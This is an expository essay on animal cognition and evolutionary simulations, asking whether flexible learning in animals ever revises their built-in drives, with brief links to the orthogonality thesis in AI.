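# How animal behavior shows flexible cognition serving rigid drives

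## The question and the terms it needs

The western scrub-jay, a bird of the crow family, hides food and comes back for it hours, days or even months later. It is clever about where and when to hide food, but it hides things stubbornly, even stones when it has no suitable food. In *The control of food-caching behavior by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, de Kort, Correia and colleagues (2007) report that jays with only one place to hide food kept hiding it there even though they were never rewarded. When jays had two places, or two successive occasions, and only one was ever rewarded, they soon chose the right one. In a further test with three places, they avoided the place from which their food had vanished and used the other two equally, although only one of those had ever been rewarded. They had apparently learned where a loss was likely, without coming to prefer the rewarded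 place.

The jay treats hiding food much as it treats eating, as something to do whether or not it leads to anything. Natural selection presumably favored hiding food as a means to eating later. But an animal's ends depend on its own psychology, and the benefit that made a behavior spread among its ancestors may play no part in it.

Many animals combine flexible means with rigid ends in this way, which raises the question of whether solving problems in the service of a want ever changes the want. The question belongs to comparative cognition, the study of how different species take in, store and use information. According to *Animal Cognition* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers often understand cognition as whatever permits flexible, goal-oriented behavior through information processing. This definition makes the pursuit of the goal flexible but leaves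 open whether the goal itself can change. People concerned with artificial intelligence ask the same question because a machine might become far better at pursuing its goals without the goals improving. That possibility follows from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Animals provide a long natural record of intelligence used to pursue goals that the animals did not choose.

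### Drives and the behavior that serves them

A drive is a motivational system, largely built in, that makes certain outcomes matter to an animal, as hunger makes food matter. From about 1900 to the 1970s, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a 2018 review, most psychologists had a narrower idea of a drive as an unpleasant state that pushes an animal to act, so that reward was simply relief. *On what motivates us*, a 2022 review, describes behavior that fits badly with that idea: hungry rats put up with painful shocks to explore somewhere new. The looser, functional definition given first doesn't imply an unpleasant state or a store of energy waiting for release.

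Instrumental behavior is behavior an animal learns or chooses because of its results, as when a cat learns to open a box with food inside. Some instrumental behavior is goal-directed action, which depends on the animal knowing what the action brings about and wanting that outcome now. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson formulated these two conditions as a belief criterion and a desire criterion. A rat that presses a lever because it expects sugar and wants it meets both. *GOALIATH*, a 2021 theory of goal-directed behavior, takes these criteria as its starting point.

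A habit is instrumental behavior that a familiar situation triggers, regardless of the outcome's current value. In 1890, William James described absent-minded people who went upstairs to dress for dinner and ended up in bed. A Pavlovian response, by contrast, is a reaction to a signal for reward or danger, and it occurs whether or not it brings any benefit. For example, a dog salivates at a bell that has regularly come before food.

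These differences matter because rigid behavior is poor evidence of a rigid drive. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets it no longer likes has a persistent habit, but its wants may have changed completely. An observer who watched only the lever pressing could wrongly conclude that the rat still wanted the pellets.

### How to test whether an animal wants the outcome

The standard test is outcome devaluation, in which experimenters make a reward less attractive and then see whether the animal does less of the behavior that earned it. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first such experiment, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then let one group eat pellets and injected them with lithium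 chloride, which made them ill. A comparison group ate pellets and was made ill at separate times. After several rounds, the first group ate fewer pellets. When both groups got the lever back, but without pellets, the rats with the aversion pressed it less.

The test depends on withholding the pellets, because a rat that received them could have learned on the spot that pressing now led to something nasty. Without them, the rat had to combine two things it had learned on different occasions, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad.

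A gentler way to devalue a food is to let the animal fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, a 2026 study, mice learned to press a lever for one flavor of a nutritional drink. They had 45 minutes of access to that flavor before one test and to a different flavor before another. Mice with only limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for, as a goal-directed animal should.

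According to the 2021 review *Place vs. Response Learning*, experimenters since the 1980s have generally concluded that a behavior was goal-directed if it drops and a habit if it persists. The second inference is less reliable. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that the treatment sometimes fails to make the outcome less attractive. Someone who still wants the outcome and keeps working for it is acting sensibly, but the experimenter mistakenly records a habit.

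Later experiments complicate the question of whether thought can alter a want. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press for sucrose in a single session and made them ill once. Afterwards the rats pressed as much as ever, unless they had first had a chance to taste the sucrose again. It seems that the illness created an aversion that the rats discovered only when they next tasted the sucrose. Balleine and colleagues call this incentive learning. Robert Rescorla found a drop in responding without a second taste, and the 2005 experiments offer a way to reconcile the two results. Sixteen thirsty rats had to pull a chain and press a lever in a set order, with half starting on the lever. Illness straight after the sucrose session, compared with illness six hours later, reduced the action nearest the reward but not the earlier one. In a second experiment, re-tasting the sucrose reduced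 the earlier action too. The researchers conclude that a Pavlovian process governs behavior close to the reward, and that earlier behavior depends on what the animal has found the outcome to be worth.

The first of these experiments was small, with eight rats per group, but its results agree with earlier work from the same laboratory. If the account is right, a rat's knowledge of how to get sucrose is flexible, but the value it places on sucrose comes from its stomach and its tongue. Devaluation can show that an animal acts on a want, but it was not designed to test whether the animal can reason its way out of one.

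### What would count as revising a drive

Suppose a rat that used to press a lever for sugar stops. It may be full, in which case its state has changed but not its drive, and it will press again tomorrow. It may have found a second lever that delivers sugar for less work, which gives it a new means to the same end. Or it may want the sugar as much as before but hold back because the lever now delivers a shock. This is suppression, which stops the pressing without changing the drive, so the rat should press again once it discovers that the shock has been switched off.

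Perhaps the rat has turned to other food because sugar made it ill. This is redirection, learning that changes which objects or actions satisfy a drive. The lithium chloride experiments are examples, since the illness put the rats off sucrose and there is no reason to think it ended their hunger. Alternatively, a drug, a hormone or a brain injury may have directly reduced the rat's appetite. Selective breeding can also reduce appetite in a line of rats over generations, without any individual rat changing. In both cases, the change comes from outside the animal's own thinking.

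Revision is a lasting change in an agent's basic desires, brought about by its own reasoning. Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that revision is impossible. In his view, reasoning traces relations between ideas or finds causes and effects, and neither moves anyone who does not already care about the things concerned. A merchant adds up an account to learn what will settle a debt, and the total would not move him if he did not want to settle it. Nor can a truth contradict a passion, because a passion, unlike a belief, does not represent anything as being so. Reasoning can only expose a mistake on which a desire rests. A person who longs for a fruit because they believe it is delicious stops longing for it when they learn otherwise, but still likes delicious things. Where reason seems to master a passion, Hume thought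 that a calm passion, such as the love of life or kindness to children, was overcoming a violent one, which amounts to suppression. He therefore called reason the "slave of the passions". His claim concerns only reasoning, so it allows illness, age and experience to change what people want. Kant and many later philosophers have rejected even this limited claim for human beings.

Hume's fruit shows why the definition needs the word "basically". To count as revision, a change must involve an outcome that the animal had sought for its own sake. The animal must pass up that outcome whether hungry or full, and keep doing so when it is free and safe. Illness, injury, hormones or bad experience must not account for the change. The change must also depend on an inference, so that it occurs in animals with the evidence needed to draw the conclusion, but not in animals that had the same meals and hardships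 and lacked one piece of that evidence. Heyes and Dickinson made the general point in 1990 that to identify the mental states behind an action, one must know what the animal would have done had its circumstances differed in specific ways. *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, another encyclopedia entry, quotes the passage.

A determined follower of Hume could explain any apparent change in what an animal wants by supposing that the change served some deeper want. If that explanation is always allowed, the theory rules nothing out. To be fair, the Humean should have to name the deeper want in advance and show that it also influences the animal's other behavior.

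Even with fair rules, evidence from animals is hard to get. A person can say that they thought something over and stopped caring about it, and a questioner can ask what they considered. People are unreliable about their own motives, but their answers give the questioner something to check. With an animal, an experimenter has only its behavior to go on. The experimenter can also hardly present evidence to an animal except through events it finds good or bad, and those events also condition it, so explanations based on reasoning and on conditioning often predict the same result.

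Simulated jays show how much behavior the second explanation can account for. In *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) ran simulated jays through 28 published experiments, including those of de Kort and colleagues. The simulated birds had hunger levels, a memory that linked places with foods, and a simple rule that raised or lowered their tendency to hide a food in a place after good or bad recoveries. They had no means of imagining the future. With ten times as many simulated birds as the real experiments had used, the model reproduced 85 to 90 percent of the most important statistical results; with equal numbers, it reproduced about half. A rival model that planned explicitly did no better. The researchers tuned the model separately for each experiment, because no single setting captured how much the experiments differed.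 The work therefore shows that jays could do all this without planning, but not that they do. If conditioning can produce behavior that looks like planning, it can presumably also produce behavior that looks like a change of heart.

The phrase "largely built in" in the definition of a drive touches on an old dispute about instinct and learning. In the first half of the twentieth century, behaviorists such as John Watson and B. F. Skinner explained animal behavior mainly by learning, and their followers worked mostly with rats and pigeons in laboratories. Ethologists such as Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen studied natural behavior and gave instinct a much larger role. *Instinct in the '50s* (Griffiths, 2004) reports that by 1950 most students of animal behavior in Britain saw Lorenz's concept of instinct as the central idea of the new ethology. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane soon objected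 to its sharp line between the instinctive and the learned, and in 1953 the American comparative psychologist Daniel Lehrman published the most important critique. According to *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, Lehrman accepted that inexperienced animals produce stereotyped behavior typical of their species, but denied that this showed the behavior had developed independently of experience. Keller and Marian Breland, who had worked with Skinner, challenged behaviorism when they found that natural behavior disrupted the tricks they had taught animals. Most researchers now hold that inheritance and experience interact in the development of any behavior. A drive can therefore depend heavily on an animal's early life and still, once formed, be unaffected by anything the animal works out for itself.

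## Theory and simulation: why evolution might fix ends and leave means free

An animal that learns from the results of its actions needs some way of scoring those results. Natural selection in effect scores animals by reproductive success, but an animal can't learn from that score. A mouse choosing a nest site would have to wait for its grandchildren to find out whether it had chosen well, and it would die before then. Even if the score came in time, it would be a single number for a whole life, and the mouse couldn't tell which of its many choices had helped.

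Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and evolution*, point out that an animal's senses supply information throughout its life, but that this information reveals only very indirectly how well the animal is doing. They suggest that evolution may convert some of it into reinforcement signals that the animal generates itself. Sweetness is a plausible example. Animals that ate sweet things tended to get energy and leave offspring, so selection could favor nervous systems that treat a sweet taste as a result worth repeating. The taste is a proxy for reproductive success that the animal gets immediately.

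An animal has to inherit proxies of this kind, because no single life contains the evidence for them. But facts such as where the ripe fruit is this month change too quickly for genes to encode, and an animal can learn them in an afternoon. So it makes sense for selection to supply the ends and leave the means to learning. This reasoning shows that a learner must start life with some inherited standard, but not that the standard must stay the same until death.

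### Inherited goals and learned actions

In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman built this division of labor into a simulation, described in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*. Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, predators to avoid and trees to hide in. As Mitchell and Forrest (1993) explain in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, each agent had two neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through links of varying strength, or weight. Both networks took in what the agent could see and how much energy it had. The evaluation network scored how good the situation was, and the action network output a step north, south, east or west. An agent's genes set the weights of its evaluation network for life, but only the starting weights of its action network, which then changed with experience.

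The agent learned from whether its situation had improved. If E(t) is its evaluation at the current step, the reinforcement signal was

r = E(t) − E(t − 1)

When r was positive, the learning rule made the agent more likely to repeat its last move in similar circumstances, and when r was negative, less likely. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, add that the agent repeated each learning update up to twenty times, stopping early if its network produced a rewarded move again or switched away from a punished one.

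Suppose an agent's genes make it value being near food. It steps east, a plant comes closer, its evaluation rises, and it becomes more likely to step toward plants. If its genes made it value being near predators, the same learning rule would teach it just as efficiently to approach them. The learning rule could not correct that mistake, but selection could, because agents that got eaten left no copies of their genes. Ackley and Littman set no standard of success besides survival and reproduction, and agents reproduced, with mutations, only if they had enough energy.

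Ackley and Littman compared populations by roughly how long they lasted before dying out. Those that both learned and evolved lasted longest, according to Mitchell and Forrest. Populations that only learned came close behind, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. The original paper gave no confidence intervals or statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulation and ran 4,000 trials of each kind, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps. Populations that learned and evolved lasted 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning alone, 864 for agents that wandered at random, and 837 for evolution alone.

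The order is the same as in the original, but it gives only modest support to the idea that selection supplies good goals. The learning-only agents inherited nothing, so selection had presumably not shaped their goals, yet they lasted almost as long as the others. Most of the benefit came from being able to learn. Two thousand steps may have been too few for selection to have much effect. Evolution alone also did poorly partly because of the networks. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced them with short lists of rules, populations that evolved without learning lasted 1,013 steps, comfortably longer than random wanderers.

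Mitchell and Forrest report that in early generations the genes for rating food as good stayed nearly constant across the population, while the genes for the starting action weights varied. Over longer runs, the pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman saw this as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which the ability to learn a useful behavior keeps animals alive long enough for mutations to make the behavior inborn. An agent that approaches food from birth does not need to learn this behavior, so it matters little whether it rates food as good.

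So selection seems to have held the goal steady only while learning depended on it. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analyzed the effect or measured its strength. If it carries over to animals, we should expect the most uniform ends in species that have the most to learn about reaching them, even though one might guess that cleverer animals would have less uniform ends.

### Why thirst can be worth having for its own sake

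While Ackley and Littman let selection find whatever goals it could, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which goals would be best. They worked in reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function is the rule that scores outcomes, and so determines what the program is trained to achieve. The theory takes this rule as given, so it does not explain where an animal's rewards come from.

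Their answer starts with a particular learner, a set of reward functions it might have, a range of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function F that scores a whole life. Giving the learner a reward function r and placing it in one of the environments produces a life history, h. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest fitness on average across the environments:

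r_best = arg max over r of the average of F(h)

The learner tries to maximize r and never sees F. Because the definition includes the learner, the best reward function depends on both how well the animal learns and the world it lives in.

In their main example, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with internal walls. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ from one life to the next. Eating removes hunger for one step. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat.

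Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a fixed value to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Oddly, a fed agent gets more reward when it is thirsty, but this matters little because agents were rarely free of hunger. The researchers therefore ignored the bottom row when they calculated the penalty for thirst. In the top row, where agents spent nearly all their time, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst, but the size of the penalty mattered a great deal. When relief from thirst was too rewarding, agents kept drinking and did not eat often enough.

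Rewarding only what counts can work less well than rewarding something that doesn't, because the benefit of a useful action may come much later. If only being fed brings reward, a hungry, thirsty agent standing at the water gains nothing immediate by drinking. The benefit is a meal in another corner, at least five squares away, and the chance of getting there before thirst returns is about 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. The agent has to learn from occasional meals that a drink many steps earlier helped. With a penalty for thirst, drinking improves its reward at once.

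The simplest fitness-based rule, which gave a positive reward for being fed and zero for everything else, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that this was also because their agents began life expecting rewards close to zero. When a rule gives hunger a slightly negative reward, whatever an agent has tried soon looks worse than what it hasn't, so it keeps trying new things. The simplest rule never gave a reward below zero, so it didn't push agents to explore in this way.

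Both explanations depend on the agent learning slowly and having a limited life. With unlimited experience, the learning method that Singh and colleagues used would find the best behavior for any reward, so an agent rewarded only for being fed would eventually learn to drink. Thirst is worth having as an end in itself because the agent's life is too short for that. An agent that could work out in advance that eating requires drinking would gain much less from thirst, so the case for separate drives weakens as understanding improves. But an animal that understands what thirst is for may still get thirsty. In the simulation, only the search across reward functions could remove thirst, and the counterpart of that search in nature is selection over many generations.

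A second experiment produced something like play. Agents could open boxes, and food in a box escaped unless the agent ate it on the very next step. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized agents slightly less for a half-open box than for ordinary hunger, so they spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they were ready for it, while agents rewarded only for fitness still had to learn what boxes were good for. An observer who saw only the first half would have found the box-opening as pointless as the scrub-jays' persistence in hiding food they never got back.

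In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain why most psychologists came to reject the idea that animals explore because exploring has led to food in the past. A signal that is rewarding only through its link with food loses its appeal unless food keeps following it. The chance to explore stays attractive without food. Monkeys, for example, will press a bar just to look out of a window. Children also explore too soon after birth to have learned its benefits. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in the value of exploring, as it did the value of food, and that the two differ only in how directly they contribute to reproductive success.

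This separates built-in rewards from the learned estimates that predict them. The two are easy to confuse from behavior alone, because a learner constantly revises its estimate of what a place or signal is worth, sometimes dramatically. When a rat stops visiting an empty feeder, it has learned not to expect food there, but it still values food.

### Agents that unlearned mating

Thirst helped the simulated agents because drinking eventually benefited them within their own lives. Mating is a harder case because it may never benefit the animal that does it. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, put 500 agents into a world with 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. A poisonous plant drained twice as much energy as an edible one supplied. Agents chose when to mate, and each parent gave a third of its energy to the child.

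When the agents evolved but did not learn, the population lasted only about 1,000 steps. Agents could not mate until they were 1,000 steps old, so there were hardly any generations for selection to act on. The researchers then let the agents learn, using the energy gained or lost from each action as the reward. These populations lasted longer, but after 15,000 steps they had almost disappeared. The agents had learned that mating used more energy than almost any other action, and they had largely given it up. They reproduced about once every 3,000 steps, while the average agent was only 1,000 steps old. Mating didn't stop entirely, because agents had to try it before they could learn to avoid it, and because they sometimes acted at random.

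Finally, Griffioen and colleagues gave mating a separate reward that did not depend on the energy it used, and the populations then survived. Even a reward of zero was enough, because every other action except eating was penalized for the energy it used.

The learning rule in the failed populations worked, and agents correctly learned that mating was a bad way to get energy. Better learners should reach this conclusion faster, and nothing in their own experience will reverse it. This is the strongest reason in these simulations to think that selection would protect some ends from learning. However, the researchers chose the mating reward themselves and suggested that later work let evolution set its size. Their experiment therefore shows that populations of this kind needed such a reward, but not that selection would have produced one.

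Their results also show that learning can allow bad behavior to persist. Many of the surviving agents had not learned to avoid poison and survived largely by doing nothing, which saved energy. In a milder world, where evolution alone could sustain a population, agents that also learned were slower to become good at choosing food. Griffioen and colleagues call this a hiding effect, in which learning keeps poorly adapted agents alive and so gives selection less chance to replace them.

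### When fixed ends become fatal

A built-in reward is useful only insofar as it is linked to survival, and that link can break. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, designed a simulation to break it. Creatures called Ents eat, reproduce and collect coins. They start with a reward of 1 for each offspring and 0.3 for each coin, although coins are useless and take time and energy to collect. Bailey then steadily increased the supply of coins. In preliminary runs with a constant supply, 50 or more coins every ten seconds had always wiped out the population, because the Ents collected coins when they should have been feeding and breeding.

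All 80 populations whose rewards stayed fixed died out. Some kept learning, which delayed their collapse, and in some the genes for body size, lifespan and other traits also evolved.

In other populations, mothers adjusted the reward weights they passed on. Each Ent inherited from its mother a weight for each kind of reward and an expectation of how much of that reward it would collect by a given age. When it became a mother, it compared what it had collected with what it had expected. Its offspring inherited a slightly higher weight for rewards that had exceeded the expectation and a slightly lower weight for those that had fallen short. Only the weight for pain stayed fixed. Of these populations, 10 of 12 survived a fast rise in coins and 8 of 10 survived a slower one. The average weight on coins fell from 0.3 to 0.04 or less, and the Ents left many coins on the ground. When Bailey instead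 made coins improve energy and fertility, their weight rose to the maximum.

When genes evolved at the same time, no population survived the fast rise, but 9 of 12 survived the slower one. All 12 populations died when coins were strongly poisonous.

An Ent that collected unusually many coins taught its offspring to value them more, but it also tended to have fewer offspring, so the lines that valued coins less gradually took over. No Ent ever worked out that coins were useless. The ends changed through inheritance and selection, under a rule that Bailey wrote and the Ents couldn't alter.

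The fixed rewards were somewhat less hopeless than the death toll suggests. Bailey notes that Ents could have earned more reward under the original function by collecting fewer coins, living longer and having more young, but they died before discovering this. As with thirst, a change in ends made up for weak learning, and a good enough planner might have survived without that change.

### What the designers assumed

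Ackley and Littman's agents kept their goals for life because the program had no mechanism for changing them. Singh and colleagues also held the reward function constant through each simulated life. Both models therefore assume constant goals, so they can't be evidence that animals' goals are constant. This also matters for AI safety, because the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, in *Biomimetic alignment*, uses the relation between genes and animal brains as a model for making AI safe.

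The models show that learning in the service of fixed goals can work well, which is a reason to think that selection might have produced it. They don't show that it works better than the alternative, because none of these studies put agents that can reason about their goals and change them into the same world as agents that can't.

The first attempts to let learning change an agent's goals would probably go badly. Suppose Ackley and Littman had allowed the learning rule to adjust the evaluation weights as well as the action weights, strengthening whatever made the evaluation rise. The easiest way to raise it would be to rate everything highly. An agent that did this would have no reason to look for food and would soon starve, so selection would favor agents that couldn't change their own evaluations in this way. But this is an argument against one crude method of changing goals. It doesn't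 rule out an agent that examines a want, finds that it fits badly with others, and gives it up.

### When flexible preferences might pay

Philosophers of biology have asked what would lead selection to favor less rigid ends. Kim Sterelny, in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), distinguishes drives from preferences. An animal governed by drives responds to bodily signals, such as thirst, according to a built-in order of priority. An animal with preferences represents states of the world as worth bringing about, including states not tied to any particular bodily signal.

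Sterelny argues that good beliefs can evolve without preferences. Predators and prey hide and deceive, so an animal may need sophisticated ways to track the outside world. The parts of its body, by contrast, live or die together, so selection can make the signals between them simple and honest, and drives that respond to honest signals work well. An animal could therefore know a great deal about its surroundings and still be motivated by a few drives. Preferences become useful when there are too many possible actions for a built-in ranking to handle, as there were for our tool-making ancestors.

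The simulations lend this some support. Singh and colleagues found that when agents had only hunger and thirst to balance, a narrow range of penalties for thirst did well. Tuning twenty drives against one another would be much harder for selection, especially if the right balance kept shifting, as it did for Bailey's Ents.

David Papineau's *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001) describes a series of increasingly capable designs for an animal. The simplest always does the same thing. Others respond to their circumstances, then to their circumstances and a current need, then to whichever of several needs is strongest. A further design learns from experience which responses bring reward. Papineau reserves the term "means-end reasoning" for a step beyond all of these, in which the animal uses general information about causes and effects to work out actions that neither it nor its ancestors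 have tried. At each stage the animal gets better at choosing what to do about its needs without having to get better at choosing the needs themselves.

Preferences in Sterelny's sense go further, because they can attach to things for which no drive exists. Even so, a new preference need not change what an animal basically wants. A toolmaker may learn to prize good flint, travel a long way for it and pass up a meal to get it. If the toolmaker wants flint for the sake of meat, the new preference is still a flexible means to an old end. It would be a revision in the strict sense only if reasoning had led the toolmaker to care about flint for its own sake, or to stop caring about meat.

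## Observations in nature: fixed action patterns and their limits

A naturalist can only watch what an animal does, while the programmer of a simulation can look up what an agent values. Some animal behavior is remarkably stereotyped. Lorenz and Tinbergen described the best-known case in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). Ethologists came to call such behavior a fixed action pattern, meaning a stereotyped sequence that is typical of a species, is released by a specific stimulus, and tends to run to completion.

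### The goose and the egg

A goose starts to retrieve an egg when she sees it outside the nest. According to Psych Web's *The Contributions of Konrad Lorenz*, she looks at the egg, looks away and looks back. She then stretches her neck out fully, waddles low to the ground toward the egg, touches it with the underside of her bill and slowly draws it in. Because an egg tends to roll to one side, she moves her bill from side to side to keep it on course. If she loses it, she goes back to the nest, sees the egg still outside and starts again.

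When Lorenz took the egg away as the goose reached for it, she still drew her bill all the way back to the nest but stopped steering from side to side. Lorenz and Tinbergen concluded that retrieval combines a pull with steering, which they called a taxis. The pull needs no further information once the egg has triggered it, while the steering responds from moment to moment to the feel of the egg. Egg retrieval, the textbook example of a fixed action pattern, is therefore only partly fixed.

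The empty pull is compatible with the goose having a goal, rather than just running off a program. Mindreadings' *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online simulation, models the goose as a control system, a device that compares what it senses with a target and acts to reduce the difference. When the thing it controls suddenly disappears, the system keeps moving much as the goose does. Anyone who explains the empty pull this way still has to say why the goose stops steering while it continues to pull.

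Egg retrieval looks more purposeful over longer periods. Prevett and Prevett (1973), in *Egg retrieval by Blue Geese*, took marked eggs from 42 nests in northern Canada and placed them at various distances from the nests. All 42 females rolled eggs back, some through thick clumps of dwarf birch, although a few did so only after the researchers moved the egg closer. One goose failed 13 times in ten minutes to get an egg up the slope to her nest, but the next day the egg was inside. Another goose nested on a small hummock, and a second female left two eggs below it. Within days, the nesting goose's four eggs and nest material were at the foot of the hummock, and the two abandoned eggs were in the nest with her own. Nobody saw the move, so its purpose is a guess. The persistence is also easy to overrate, because an egg that stays outside the nest keeps triggering the same movement.

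Lorenz also tested how specific the releasing stimulus has to be. He put a model egg the size of a football beside a bird's nest, and the bird tried to retrieve it. When a normal egg lay next to the model, the bird neglected its own egg and struggled in vain to retrieve the giant one. Lorenz called an exaggerated stimulus that works better than the natural one a supernormal stimulus. Psych Web cites the zoologist Aubrey Manning's explanation that larger eggs are usually healthier and that, since giant eggs never occur in nature, a preference for size needed no upper limit near the natural range. The preference is a proxy that works until someone introduces an artificial giant egg, much as collecting coins was harmless to Bailey's simulated creatures until coins became plentiful.

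### The Sphex wasp

Digger wasps are the subject of a more famous story about rigidity. A female *Sphex* paralyzes a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in, then comes out and pulls it inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in again. She will supposedly repeat this no matter how many times the cricket is moved. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularized the story, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behavior that only seems intelligent.

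*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) reviews the original observations. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving one wasp's cricket forty times, until "her persistence vanquished mine". Other wasps in that colony were just as obstinate. But in a second colony, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few rounds. The next day, in a third place, he could fool the wasps every time. He concluded, without saying why, that the quick learners were exceptions. Around 1900 the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test on a wasp of a related species. She stopped making the extra visit to her burrow after about four repetitions on two of the days, and after seven on the last.

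A popular biology book of 1931 by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells reported both results. The engineer Dean Wooldridge probably took the story from that book. When he retold it in 1963, he left out the Peckhams' wasp and Fabre's name, and philosophers then copied his version.

Later observers also got mixed results. Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, made a caterpillar-hunting wasp repeat her routine up to twenty times before she changed it. Walter Teschner confirmed that figure in 1959, but found that a related species gave up after three or four repetitions. He also noticed that some wasps use the inspection visit to turn around inside the burrow, so they can't skip a needless inspection until they learn a new way to turn.

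Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen positions in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the loop by drawing the prey in, five gave up searching, and four failed to finish for other reasons. Keijzer rightly stresses that many digger wasps stop repeating after a few trials, so the legend is exaggerated. But the tendency is real, and in Brockmann's test more wasps stayed in the loop than broke it. She thought the tendency was useful because prey that a wasp pulls in backward can easily get stuck.

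The same insects can be flexible about other things. Baerends replaced natural burrows with plaster ones so that he could change what was in them. His wasps looked after several nests at once, inspected each before the day's hunting, and based the number of caterpillars they brought on the larva's size and the food left. One inspection affected what a wasp did for the rest of that day and the day after.

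Both sides in this long argument were concerned with how the wasp pursues her goal. A wasp that breaks out of the loop has found a shorter way to get a cricket into a burrow, but she is just as driven to get it there as a wasp that keeps repeating the same steps.

### Beavers and the sound of water

Beavers show greater skill, possibly in response to a simpler trigger. In the 1960s the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson raised young beavers apart from their parents. According to Gizmodo's *How to manipulate a beaver*, they built dams using their parents' techniques when he released them into running water. In still or very slow water, they burrowed into the mud and built nothing.

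Wilsson then played recordings of running water through a loudspeaker, and the beavers built over the speaker. Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build* reports that they did this even on a dry concrete floor. In another test, water escaped silently through a clear pipe while the speaker played elsewhere, and the beavers responded to the speaker rather than the leak. According to Gizmodo, however, the structures they built in response to recordings were usually not dams. The sound apparently triggers building, and other features of the site help determine what the beavers build. In *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow*, Hartman separated the flow of water from its sound in tests of a single captive beaver. The beaver responded to the sound but showed no systematic response to the water level.

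Researchers who study wild beavers tend to describe the animals' motives differently. *Activity of beavers as an ecological factor*, a study of a Polish river, names safety as beavers' main motive for building, with the sound of water as a stimulus in specific cases. According to the review *Beaver*, beavers prefer deep, slow water, where they feel safe from predators, and they typically build dams where the water is less than about 0.7 meters deep. But a beaver may build a dam without seeking the benefit it brings, just as a jay may hide things without aiming to store food. Shallow streams also tend to be noisy, so a beaver that wanted only to silence the water would build in many of the same places.

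Experiments by the French zoologist P. B. Richard count against the idea that beavers respond only to the sound of running water. His beavers eventually blocked a pipe that silently drained their pond. They seem to have responded to the loss of water as well as to its sound, though they worked much faster when they could hear it.

Whatever triggers dam building, beavers build with what is available. *Beaver in tidal habitat*, a 2026 study of dams in the Pacific Northwest, describes dams between 5 and 172 centimeters high. Some used slumped banks, and one large dam included a derelict boat that filled the channel, which no inherited program could have a specific step for using.

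### Birds that reject the egg and feed the chick

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Soon after hatching, the young cuckoo pushes the host's eggs and chicks out, and the foster parents feed it until it is much bigger than they are. Many hosts throw out foreign eggs, and some appear to learn how. Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014), in *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, tested great reed warblers in Hungary. They put a foreign egg into the empty nest before the warbler started laying, and later replaced one of its five eggs with another foreign egg. Seven of the eight first-time breeders accepted both. The eleven older birds rejected foreign eggs more often, and four accepted the first egg but threw out the second.

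The older birds may have learned what their own eggs look like, but they also differed from the young ones in other ways, such as having seen more cuckoos. The 2023 study *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* gives experimental support for learning in another species, the American robin. The robins' earlier experience changed their later decisions about foreign eggs.

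The cuckoo chick looks nothing like the host's young, and has a much redder mouth. Yet according to *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, even hosts that reject odd-looking eggs never reject the common cuckoo's chick. In 1993 the biologist Arnon Lotem proposed that hosts may do better not to learn to recognize their chicks. If a host learned what its young look like from its first brood, and that brood was parasitized, the only chick it saw would be a cuckoo. It would then mistake cuckoos for its own young and reject its real chicks in later years. Learning to recognize eggs is less risky, because the host's own eggs are usually in the nest beside the cuckoo's.

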